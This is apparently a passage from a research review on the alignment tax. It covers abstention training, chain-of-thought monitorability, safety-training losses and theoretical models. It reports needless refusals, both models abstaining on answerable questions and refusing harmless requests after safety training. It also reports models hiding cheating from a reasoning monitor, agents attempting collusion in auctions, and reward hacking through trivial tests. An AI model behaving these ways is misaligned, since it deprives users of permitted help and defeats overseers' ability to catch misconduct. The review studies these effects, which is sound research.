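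*KARL* (2026) reports a similar trap. A model rewarded only for correct answers soon stopped abstaining and became more accurate, but also gave many wrong answers. Models rewarded for abstaining often ended up refusing every question. Once all the responses in a group are refusals, they earn the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. The solver that Agarwal and colleagues trained alone, with a small reward for abstaining, had much the same problem.

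Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen even when the penalty is correct. Suppose a model answers with probability *s*. If answering every question would lose points on average, training lowers *s*, even for questions the model can answer, because the same part of the model makes the choice for all of them. The effect of training on the model's tendency to answer is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), so it fades as *s* approaches zero. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but its pull weakens by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions that it could still solve.

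Another remedy is to penalise needless refusals as well. *Abstain-R1* (2026) mixed answerable with unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for refusing the answerable ones, accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 restored more of that accuracy than a penalty of 0.5, and the model still handled the unanswerable questions well. But this takes extra supervision, because the developer has to know which questions are answerable.

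#### When the size of the penalty disappears

Training can also cancel out the size of the penalty that the developer chose. A popular method called GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong and half are abstentions. The wrong ones end up with −1 and the abstentions with +1, whether the penalty is 1 or 9.

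Che and colleagues prove that when answers become rare, this division makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1. A developer who set the penalty at 4.5, to make the model answer only when it is at least 82% confident, would then be training it to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) removed the division so that a single model could follow whatever threshold the user requested. This created the opposite problem, because the penalty for an error is 9 at a threshold of 90% and 99 at 99%, so a few errors at high thresholds can dominate training and make it unstable. Training rewards aren't money, but a developer still can't use arbitrarily large numbers.

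Multiplying all the rewards for a given threshold by 1 − *t* keeps them small. A correct answer then earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this version, so at a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The scaling doesn't change the best action for a model that calculates expected rewards. But He and colleagues found that using the smaller rewards throughout training could make it harder for the model to learn when to abstain, so they started with the original rewards and gradually moved to the smaller ones.

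In tests of a model with 4 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, raising the requested confidence from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Multiplying these averages suggests that correct answers fell from roughly 55 to 41 per hundred questions, while wrong ones fell from 26 to 10. The model thus gave about 14 fewer correct answers and 16 fewer wrong ones. The loss of correct answers was moderate, but the model's 81% accuracy was still well short of the 90% the user requested.

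### When a penalty weakens learning

Che and colleagues recommend a different solution to excessive abstention. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and a proper scoring rule rewards the report. The developer applies the threshold only after training, by withholding answers whose reported confidence is too low. In their experiments, this increased the number of questions answered and, at the same time, improved accuracy and the quality of the confidence reports.

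*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers. Missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray is much worse than raising a false alarm, so developers often give missed cases more weight in training. The experiment used a weight of 99 for pneumonia and 1 for everything else. The researchers trained one group of models with these weights and another without them, then adjusted the second group's predictions to account for the weights.

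The models trained without weights did better, even on the weighted measure that the others were trained to optimise:

| Class with the higher weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats, among 10 kinds of image | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
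| Maple trees, among 100 kinds | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

These are averages over five runs. For every class in the table except infiltration, the worst run without weights beat the best run with them. The effect on final diagnoses was smaller. A measure of the diagnoses' usefulness rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and stayed the same for infiltration.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating learning what an image shows from choosing what to report, both of which the training reward has to encourage. With the weights in place, the best report for an image with a probability *q* of pneumonia is 99*q*/(99*q* + 1 − *q*), which is 92% when *q* is 10% and 99% when *q* is 50%. Learning whether *q* is 10% or 50% hardly changes the model's report, so it adds little to its reward.

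The forecaster's curve *G* shows the size of the effect. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a model that starts at 50% and learns the answer reduces its expected loss by about 0.69. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have the same ratio of 99 to 1 and average 1, the reduction is only about 0.06. Unlike the bonus that stopped the forecaster from sabotaging a product, the weights change the curvature of *G*. Scaling up all the weights equally wouldn't help much, since developers would normally offset it with smaller training steps.

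Autor and colleagues found that the weighting greatly improved the weighted measure compared with unadjusted, unweighted predictions. It also makes learning more valuable for some extreme probabilities, so it might work better where the basic task is very easy. But in these experiments, developers could get the right balance of errors without reducing learning, so the 7% loss was avoidable. Doing so requires a model that reports probabilities and a separate rule for acting on them, which is easier to arrange for an X-ray classifier than for an agent that chooses its own actions.

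### Paying for readable reasoning

Reasoning models write a *chain of thought* before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Such monitoring makes harmful actions easier to catch but doesn't remove the incentive for them. The *monitorability tax* is the lost performance or extra computation that a developer accepts to keep the reasoning readable.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured monitorability by testing how well a monitor could predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model had cheated or relied on a hint. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor.

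To estimate the tax, OpenAI trained a series of models, varying the amount of computation used in their initial training a hundredfold. It then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming, and tested each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A likely reason is that a larger model can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

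What the developer gives up depends on the baseline. The small model is about as capable as the large model at low effort, but uses more computing per answer. If the developer would otherwise have used that extra computing to let the large model reason for longer, it ends up with slightly less capability instead. OpenAI calls both the extra computing and the lost capability a "monitorability tax". The comparison leaves out the extra time users spend waiting. The size of the tax is also uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one noticeably departed from the pattern of the others.

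Developers can also limit the extra computing to cases they decide to inspect. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about its answer, and reading the reasoning it produced in reply, made the model easier to monitor.

#### Restoring reasoning that training has removed

Developers often reward short reasoning to save computing power, which gives the model an incentive to leave out steps that a monitor might need. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured the drawbacks of undoing this. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. Another AI model rated its monitorability from 0 to 4, based on how complete and understandable the reasoning was. On a set of difficult science questions, the rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

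They then gave the model further training that rewarded reasoning from which its answer was easier to predict. The results show how much of the lost monitorability this recovered and how much of the saving in reasoning length it gave up:

| Questions | Lost monitorability recovered | Saving given up |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult science | 56.3% | 19.8% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 42.4% | 17.8% |
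| Competition mathematics | 23.6% | 27.5% |

On the science questions, the developer recovered more than half of the lost monitorability by giving up about a fifth of the saving in computation. The tradeoff was much worse in mathematics, where the share of the saving given up was larger than the share of monitorability recovered. The model's accuracy on the general and mathematical questions stayed the same or improved, so the drawback there was mainly the extra computation.

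Penalising suspicious reasoning directly can backfire, because a model can avoid the penalty by continuing to cheat without writing down its intention to do so. Anwar and colleagues tried their method on a small programming model that had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor in this way. The monitor then caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4% but still less than half. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

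### More than one agent

No experiment with these methods varied the number of agents, so there is no measured counterpart to the Θ(*n*) results for payments, but some of the growth can be worked out. A company that runs many copies of one model needs to collect the overseer's approval scores only once, during training. Extra reasoning and withheld answers are a burden on every task, so their total burden grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If each copy does the same amount of work, the total grows linearly with the number of copies, and the burden per task doesn't change.

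The price of removing harmful incentives could grow differently if the agents affected one another's rewards. Farquhar and colleagues tried to study this with two agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent could profitably outbid the other in half of the auctions, so they could have taken turns winning at very low prices. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to collude this way and MONA to prevent it.

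During ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of colluding. In one, an agent opened with a bid of 0.0001 if the item was worth more to it than usual and 0.01 if it was worth less. But the agents never settled on any of these methods, and eventually bid up to their limits just as they did under MONA. This left no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent, and Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the training setup was the reason.

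## The alignment tax: definitions, measurements and the dispute over its sign

The good strategies that MONA misses and the extra computing needed for readable reasoning are both part of the *alignment tax*. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines this as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned rather than unaligned. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on the tax to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Most studies measure the tax as the fall in benchmark scores after safety training. That fall can be much larger or smaller than the loss from removing a harmful incentive.

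### One name for several costs

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) divides the alignment tax into three kinds. The *performance tax* is the performance a model loses compared with an unaligned baseline. The *development tax* covers researchers' time, computing and payments to people who give feedback. The *time-to-deployment tax* is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. Developers can often lower one tax by raising another, for instance by training for longer to protect the model's abilities.

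Leike worries that these taxes discourage companies from using alignment techniques, especially in a highly competitive market. The competitive disadvantage can be far larger than the tax. Suppose two companies sell equally accurate models at the same price, and one makes its model safer but 2% less accurate. If customers care only about accuracy, that company loses all of them. If both companies make the same change, neither loses customers to the other. This is why coordination matters to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. According to the EA Forum, one of his two main approaches is to get developers to accept the tax, such as by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax.

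### Preference training and the penalty for drifting

Much of the early evidence comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's responses, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people will prefer. The first model then trains with those predictions as its reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so training maximises

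E[*r*] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here *r* is the predicted preference, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses from π.

Suppose a model can either refuse a request or comply with it, and initially does each half the time. Training it to refuse 90% of the time gives a divergence of 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. With β = 0.5, the penalty is about 0.18, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward for refusing is at least 0.46 higher than the reward for complying.

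The penalty protects old abilities by keeping the model close to its starting point, but it limits useful changes along with harmful ones. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with *replay*, which mixes general training data into the safety training. OpenAI used replay for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained on human preferences. Replay can reduce the loss of ability but requires more computation.

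Lin and colleagues followed with a broader study in 2024. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Of the remedies they tried, averaging the model's weights from before and after training worked best.

### What safety training did to reasoning models

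Reasoning models give clearer examples of large losses. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and trained it to imitate safe answers to 1,000 harmful questions. They tried two sets of answers. Those in SafeChain contain long reasoning, while those in DirectRefusal contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The researchers measured accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and one of graduate-level science, and used 1,000 other harmful questions to test safety:

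| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 4 percentage points for each point of accuracy lost, and DirectRefusal lowered it by about 2. On one of the mathematics benchmarks, DirectRefusal reduced accuracy from 91.6% to 48.8%, below the 65.2% scored by the model without reasoning training. This is probably because the model learned to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites another study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better tradeoff, so brevity may not be the whole explanation.

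The tax also varied between models. On a reasoning model from DeepSeek, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science benchmark by just 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third model, LIMO, accuracy fell by 8 points and harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The training took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 minutes with SafeChain on eight high-end graphics processors. The development tax was therefore tiny compared with the lost accuracy, although these times exclude data preparation.

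### Lost calibration, and what it costs to recover it

A model can keep its accuracy and still become less useful if its confidence no longer matches how likely it is to be right. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured this mismatch with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right 40% of the time has an error of 0.5.

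One study compared seven pretrained models with the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions and behave well. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy changed by at most 3 percentage points, and it improved for some models. Calibration error rose for all of them, from between 0.02 and 0.07 before the extra training to between 0.33 and 0.66 after it. On a science benchmark, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, with no comparable increase in accuracy.

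Hu and colleagues' remedy is to blend the weights of the two versions. In its simplest form, the blend is (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁, where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ₁ for the tuned ones. Their main results use a version of this that follows a curve between the two. Blending needs no further training, and for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, it had these effects:

| Weight on the tuned model, λ | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | Instructions followed | Toxicity safety score |
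|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The even blend was more accurate than either original model and halved the tuned model's calibration error, but it followed far fewer instructions and lost nearly all of the reduction in toxicity. Even at λ = 0.9, where the blend still followed instructions well, it lost about two thirds of that reduction. The method recovers calibration partly by undoing the alignment that had damaged it.

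Hu and colleagues argue that blending adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the less safe pretrained model. That offers little reassurance to a company whose users get the blended model. Every blend of Qwen-2.5-7B was also an exception in their own results, scoring slightly lower on toxicity safety than the pretrained version.

A developer who only wants better calibration could use *temperature scaling*, which lowers the model's stated confidence without changing its ranking of the answers. It can't improve accuracy, and it needs labelled examples for each task. But it doesn't change the safety training, so developers can avoid at least part of this tax.

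### Removing the conflict from each training step

Blending treats all the changes made in training alike, whereas Sun, Zhang and colleagues try to remove only those that damage general abilities. During safety training, they regularly use small samples of general tasks to find the directions in which changing the weights would affect performance on those tasks. They then subtract any part of the safety update that points in those directions.

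For example, suppose a safety update moves the weights 3 units in a direction that affects general performance and 4 units in a perpendicular direction that doesn't. The method keeps only the 4 units. For a small step, progress on safety is proportional to the squared length of the update that remains, so the model makes 16/25, or 64%, of the progress the full update would have made. The developer accepts slower progress on safety to preserve general performance.

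The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first to imitate safe answers and then to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. Selected results show the effect of adding the projection, as the subtraction is called:

| Test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
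| Following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| General knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Robustness to altered text | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |

The projection restored almost all of the lost ability to follow instructions, with no clear loss of safety, but general knowledge fell further than it did under ordinary training.

The paper's headline figure is a rise in average gain from 33.98% to 42.74%. This figure averages the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, so a small change in a very low score has a large effect. Short factual questions, where the score rose from 0.5 to 3.0, account for about 7.5 of the extra 8.8 points. The recovery in instruction following is more impressive, but it contributes less than 2 points.

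With imitation training alone, the method also raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Replay with 10,000 general examples took over 4 hours. Both remedies therefore exchange a performance tax for a development tax in the form of longer training.

#### Keeping the changes that help

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that subtracts part of the safety update only when that part would harm reasoning. If the update moves 3 units in a direction that harms reasoning and 4 in a neutral one, the method keeps only the 4, as the earlier method does. If the 3 units would improve reasoning, it keeps the whole update, whereas the earlier method would still remove them.

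Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that the remaining loss depends only on second-order effects, which become negligible as training steps get smaller. Real steps aren't infinitely small, so this result limits the tax but doesn't guarantee that it is zero.

They applied the method to models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average over five capability benchmarks fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The capability change includes a 6-point drop on a coding benchmark, partly offset by gains elsewhere, mainly in general knowledge. The capability average rose slightly for the models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. The largest model's general knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

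These results probably understate the tax. The models also trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, which could have raised their scores and hidden damage from the safety training. A fairer baseline would be a model given the same reasoning training but no safety training. The theoretical analysis uses that baseline for each step, but the published results use the original model as the baseline.

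The capability benchmarks also don't measure most of the harm from unnecessary refusals. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% of harmless requests on three tests designed to provoke such refusals. After safety training without harmless examples, it refused 48%. Adding harmless examples cut this to 22%, but the average score on two safety tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1. A model can therefore have almost no alignment tax in mathematics and still refuse many harmless requests.

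### Safety training from the start

Developers can also change what a model learns about AI before they train it to be an assistant. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of the models, about 1% of the pretraining text was synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in difficult situations. All the models then went through the same assistant training.

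The test asked models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, models trained without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for models trained with them. Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to 45%. Adding them only in the last 1% of the initial training was slightly less effective but reduced average performance by only 2 points.

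It is unclear how much of that loss was due to alignment. Other researchers had tuned the original mixture of text for several of the same benchmarks, so adding almost anything to it might have lowered the scores. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat it to see how much results vary by chance.

### Young's geometric theory

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) develops a theory from the geometric picture that the projection methods rely on. A language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in another makes the model more capable. Alignment training moves the point by at most a distance *B*, the budget. RLHF's penalty for drifting roughly sets this budget.

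If α is the angle between the two directions, the greatest possible safety gain Δ*S* for a given change in capability Δ*C* is

Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ*C*²).

Suppose the angle is 120° and the budget is 1. With no change in capability, the model can gain sin 120°, or 0.866, in safety. If the developer accepts a capability loss of 0.5, the safety gain is (−0.5)(−0.5) + 0.866 × √0.75 = 1, the most the budget allows. Safety improves less with each further loss of capability. The first 0.1 lost adds about 0.046 to safety, while going from a loss of 0.4 to 0.5 adds only 0.006.

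Young defines the *tax rate* as τ = cos²α for a single capability. With several capabilities, τ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies in the space they span. The safety gain available without changing any capability is *B*√(1 − τ). At 120° the tax rate is 0.25, so √(1 − τ) is again 0.866.

Squaring the cosine discards its sign, however, so the tax rate doesn't distinguish between safety and capability that conflict and those that support each other. With a budget of 1:

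| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at the greatest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.866 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.866 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

At 60° the developer gets the safest model by making it more capable, yet the tax rate is the same as at 120°. Young derives a "negative tax" for cases in which capability improvements also increase safety. The paper's formula gives Δ*S* = Δ*C* at 0°, so safety and capability rise together there, and the hard case is 180°. But elsewhere the paper describes an angle near 0° as the hard case, in which any safety gain comes with a nearly equal loss of capability.

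#### Which part of the tax shrinks with size

Young also predicts how the tax rate changes with the size of the model. A model with *d* dimensions has to fit a large number of features into them, so unrelated features overlap slightly by accident. If *m*′ capabilities overlap with safety only by accident, and their directions are random, then

τ ≈ τ₀ + *m*′/*d*.

With 100 such capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, the accidental part is about 0.024. Doubling the number of dimensions halves it, but it doesn't shrink if the number of capabilities grows just as fast.

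The other part, τ₀, comes from the tasks themselves and stays the same at any size. Young suggests that persuasive writing and manipulation may use the same skills, and that knowledge of advanced chemistry is hard to separate from knowledge of dangerous compounds. Because τ₀ is also a sum of squares, it includes any permanent overlap that makes safety and capability support each other, even though such overlap wouldn't be a tax.

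Developers could test the prediction by measuring the loss on each task in a family of models of different sizes. A loss that shrinks as models grow would suggest accidental overlap, while one that levels off would suggest a lasting conflict. Young leaves this test to future work, and notes that earlier results such as Huang and colleagues' would also fit many other explanations. The theory applies only to small changes and average behaviour. It also assumes the safety direction is known, though finding the right one may be the harder problem.

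### Agreement among many agents

Young's theory describes one developer changing one model. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies how much *N* agents, some of them human, have to communicate to agree on *M* objectives. They agree on an objective if their estimates of it differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi's lower bound on the communication needed in the worst case is

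Ω(*MN*² log(1/ε)) bits.

Ω means that the requirement grows at least this fast, ignoring constant factors. This lower bound would double if the number of objectives doubled or if the permitted disagreement fell from 1% to 0.01%, and it would quadruple if the number of agents doubled.

The proof gives each agent a random private number and makes the objective depend on the sum of these numbers. For any two agents to agree, one must learn the other's number fairly precisely, which takes about log(1/ε) bits. Nayebi adds up these bits over all *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs and over *M* objectives, each with its own numbers.

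Adding up the pairs appears to overcount, because one message can help many pairs agree. In the same example, each agent could send its rounded number to a coordinator, who would send everyone the total. With 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, about 17 bits per agent in each direction are enough, or 34,000 bits in all, compared with about 3 million from the sum over pairs. The argument does show that every agent has to reveal something about its number for every objective, so the communication needed in this example grows at least linearly in both *N* and *M*.

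Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement, but it could take vastly longer. The number of messages it needs is at most of the order of

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²),

where *D* is the number of possible states of the world relevant to a task. For ten agents, one objective and ε = δ = 0.1, the second term alone is 100 billion, and *D* can be much larger still. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small set of objectives instead of trying to encode all human values, and concentrate oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

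This communication burden differs from a payment to agents because the agents in Nayebi's model follow the communication procedure honestly, so there is no harmful incentive to remove. The amount of data is also small. For ten agents, a thousand objectives and ε = 0.01, *MN*² log₂(1/ε) is about 660,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes. Getting people to work out what they want and express it precisely would take much more effort than sending the data. But a company could do that once and copy the resulting model, whereas it has to pay bonuses to forecasters or careful workers every time.

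### Whether the tax can be negative

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post written soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, argues that alignment can make AI systems more capable. The hope is to find techniques so useful that companies would adopt them to stay competitive, even if they cared little about safety. The main example is RLHF, which made GPT-4 better behaved and far more useful than the version without it. The leading companies all use it.

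Anthropic's 2022 paper on RLHF found that alignment training improved large models but imposed a tax on those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. Young's theory could explain this difference by accidental overlap, which shrinks in larger models. Anthropic explains it partly by larger models forgetting less. Under either explanation, more demanding safety training, such as Huang and colleagues' training on refusals, could still impose a tax on large models.

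Several replies question the comparison. RLHF usually rewards helpful and harmless answers together, and one commenter expects rewarding only helpfulness to produce an even more capable model. Suppose a pretrained model scores 50 on some measure of usefulness, training for helpfulness alone raises this to 80, and training for both helpfulness and harmlessness raises it to 77. The tax is −27 compared with the pretrained model, but 3 compared with the model trained only for helpfulness. The second figure is closer to the usefulness lost by making the model safe, because a company that ignored safety would still train its model to be helpful.

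The authors respond that some techniques produce inseparable gains in safety and capability. They cite process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, and point to OpenAI's reasoning models as evidence that it improves both. A commenter replies that OpenAI hasn't said whether it used process supervision for those models.

A technique that improves capabilities can still have a positive tax if the same money would have improved them more when spent another way. Another commenter distinguishes the effect of alignment work on a system's usefulness from how much harder it is to build a safe powerful AI than a dangerous one. Alignment work could make systems more useful while the extra difficulty of building a safe one remained a serious obstacle.

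The most critical reply is that RLHF makes alignment worse by hiding failures, since it teaches models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad. The counterargument is that without such training, models would readily help people make weapons. Both could be right, because the training could reduce misuse while making some other problems harder to notice.

Part of the dispute depends on definitions. The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which rules out a negative tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues count any improvement as a tax of zero. Sun, Zhang and colleagues subtract the later score from the earlier one, so their measure can be negative.

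Removing a harmful incentive can also improve a model's performance, if the incentive would have led the model to do bad work. MONA's coding task is a better example of this than RLHF, because the comparison isolated the incentive to write trivial tests, and removing it produced better programs.

### What a lower benchmark score can mean

Most studies of the alignment tax don't compare two reward schemes in this way. Huang and colleagues trained their model to imitate example answers, without using a reward scheme. The model lost accuracy because of that training, so the loss doesn't measure what a developer would lose by no longer rewarding a particular harmful action.

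A model's score can fall after safety training for several reasons. Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100 on a set of harmless questions before the training and 70 afterwards. Of the ten questions it no longer gets credit for, it might refuse four because they sound dangerous, answer three correctly but in a style the automatic grader doesn't accept, and have forgotten how to answer the other three. The developer could recover the first four by training the model on harmless questions and the next three by fixing the grader, so the ten-point drop would greatly overstate the loss that safety requires.

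Forgetting may also be avoidable. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that 100 to 200 general examples per protected ability were enough to preserve much of the performance lost in ordinary safety training. They also list possible causes of a lower score other than forgetting, including poor training data, badly chosen training settings and benchmark sensitivity.

Safety scores can be misleading for similar reasons. A model that is less able to answer harmful questions can look safer without being more inclined to refuse them. Huang and colleagues asked a reasoning model for "the f word" in Spanish, which counts as a harmful question in their test. The original model worked out the answer. After training on SafeChain, the model still didn't refuse, but it failed to find the right word. They suggest that its reasoning had deteriorated.

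A developer could measure how removing one harmful incentive affects a model's usefulness by training two copies from the same starting point, with the same data and compute, and changing only the part of the reward that favours the harmful action. The developer would then compare the copies on harmless tasks. Making them answer questions they had declined would help distinguish refusals from lost ability, and grading the content of their answers would reduce the effect of style. The developer would need to repeat the training several times, because two copies' scores can differ by a few points even when their rewards are identical.
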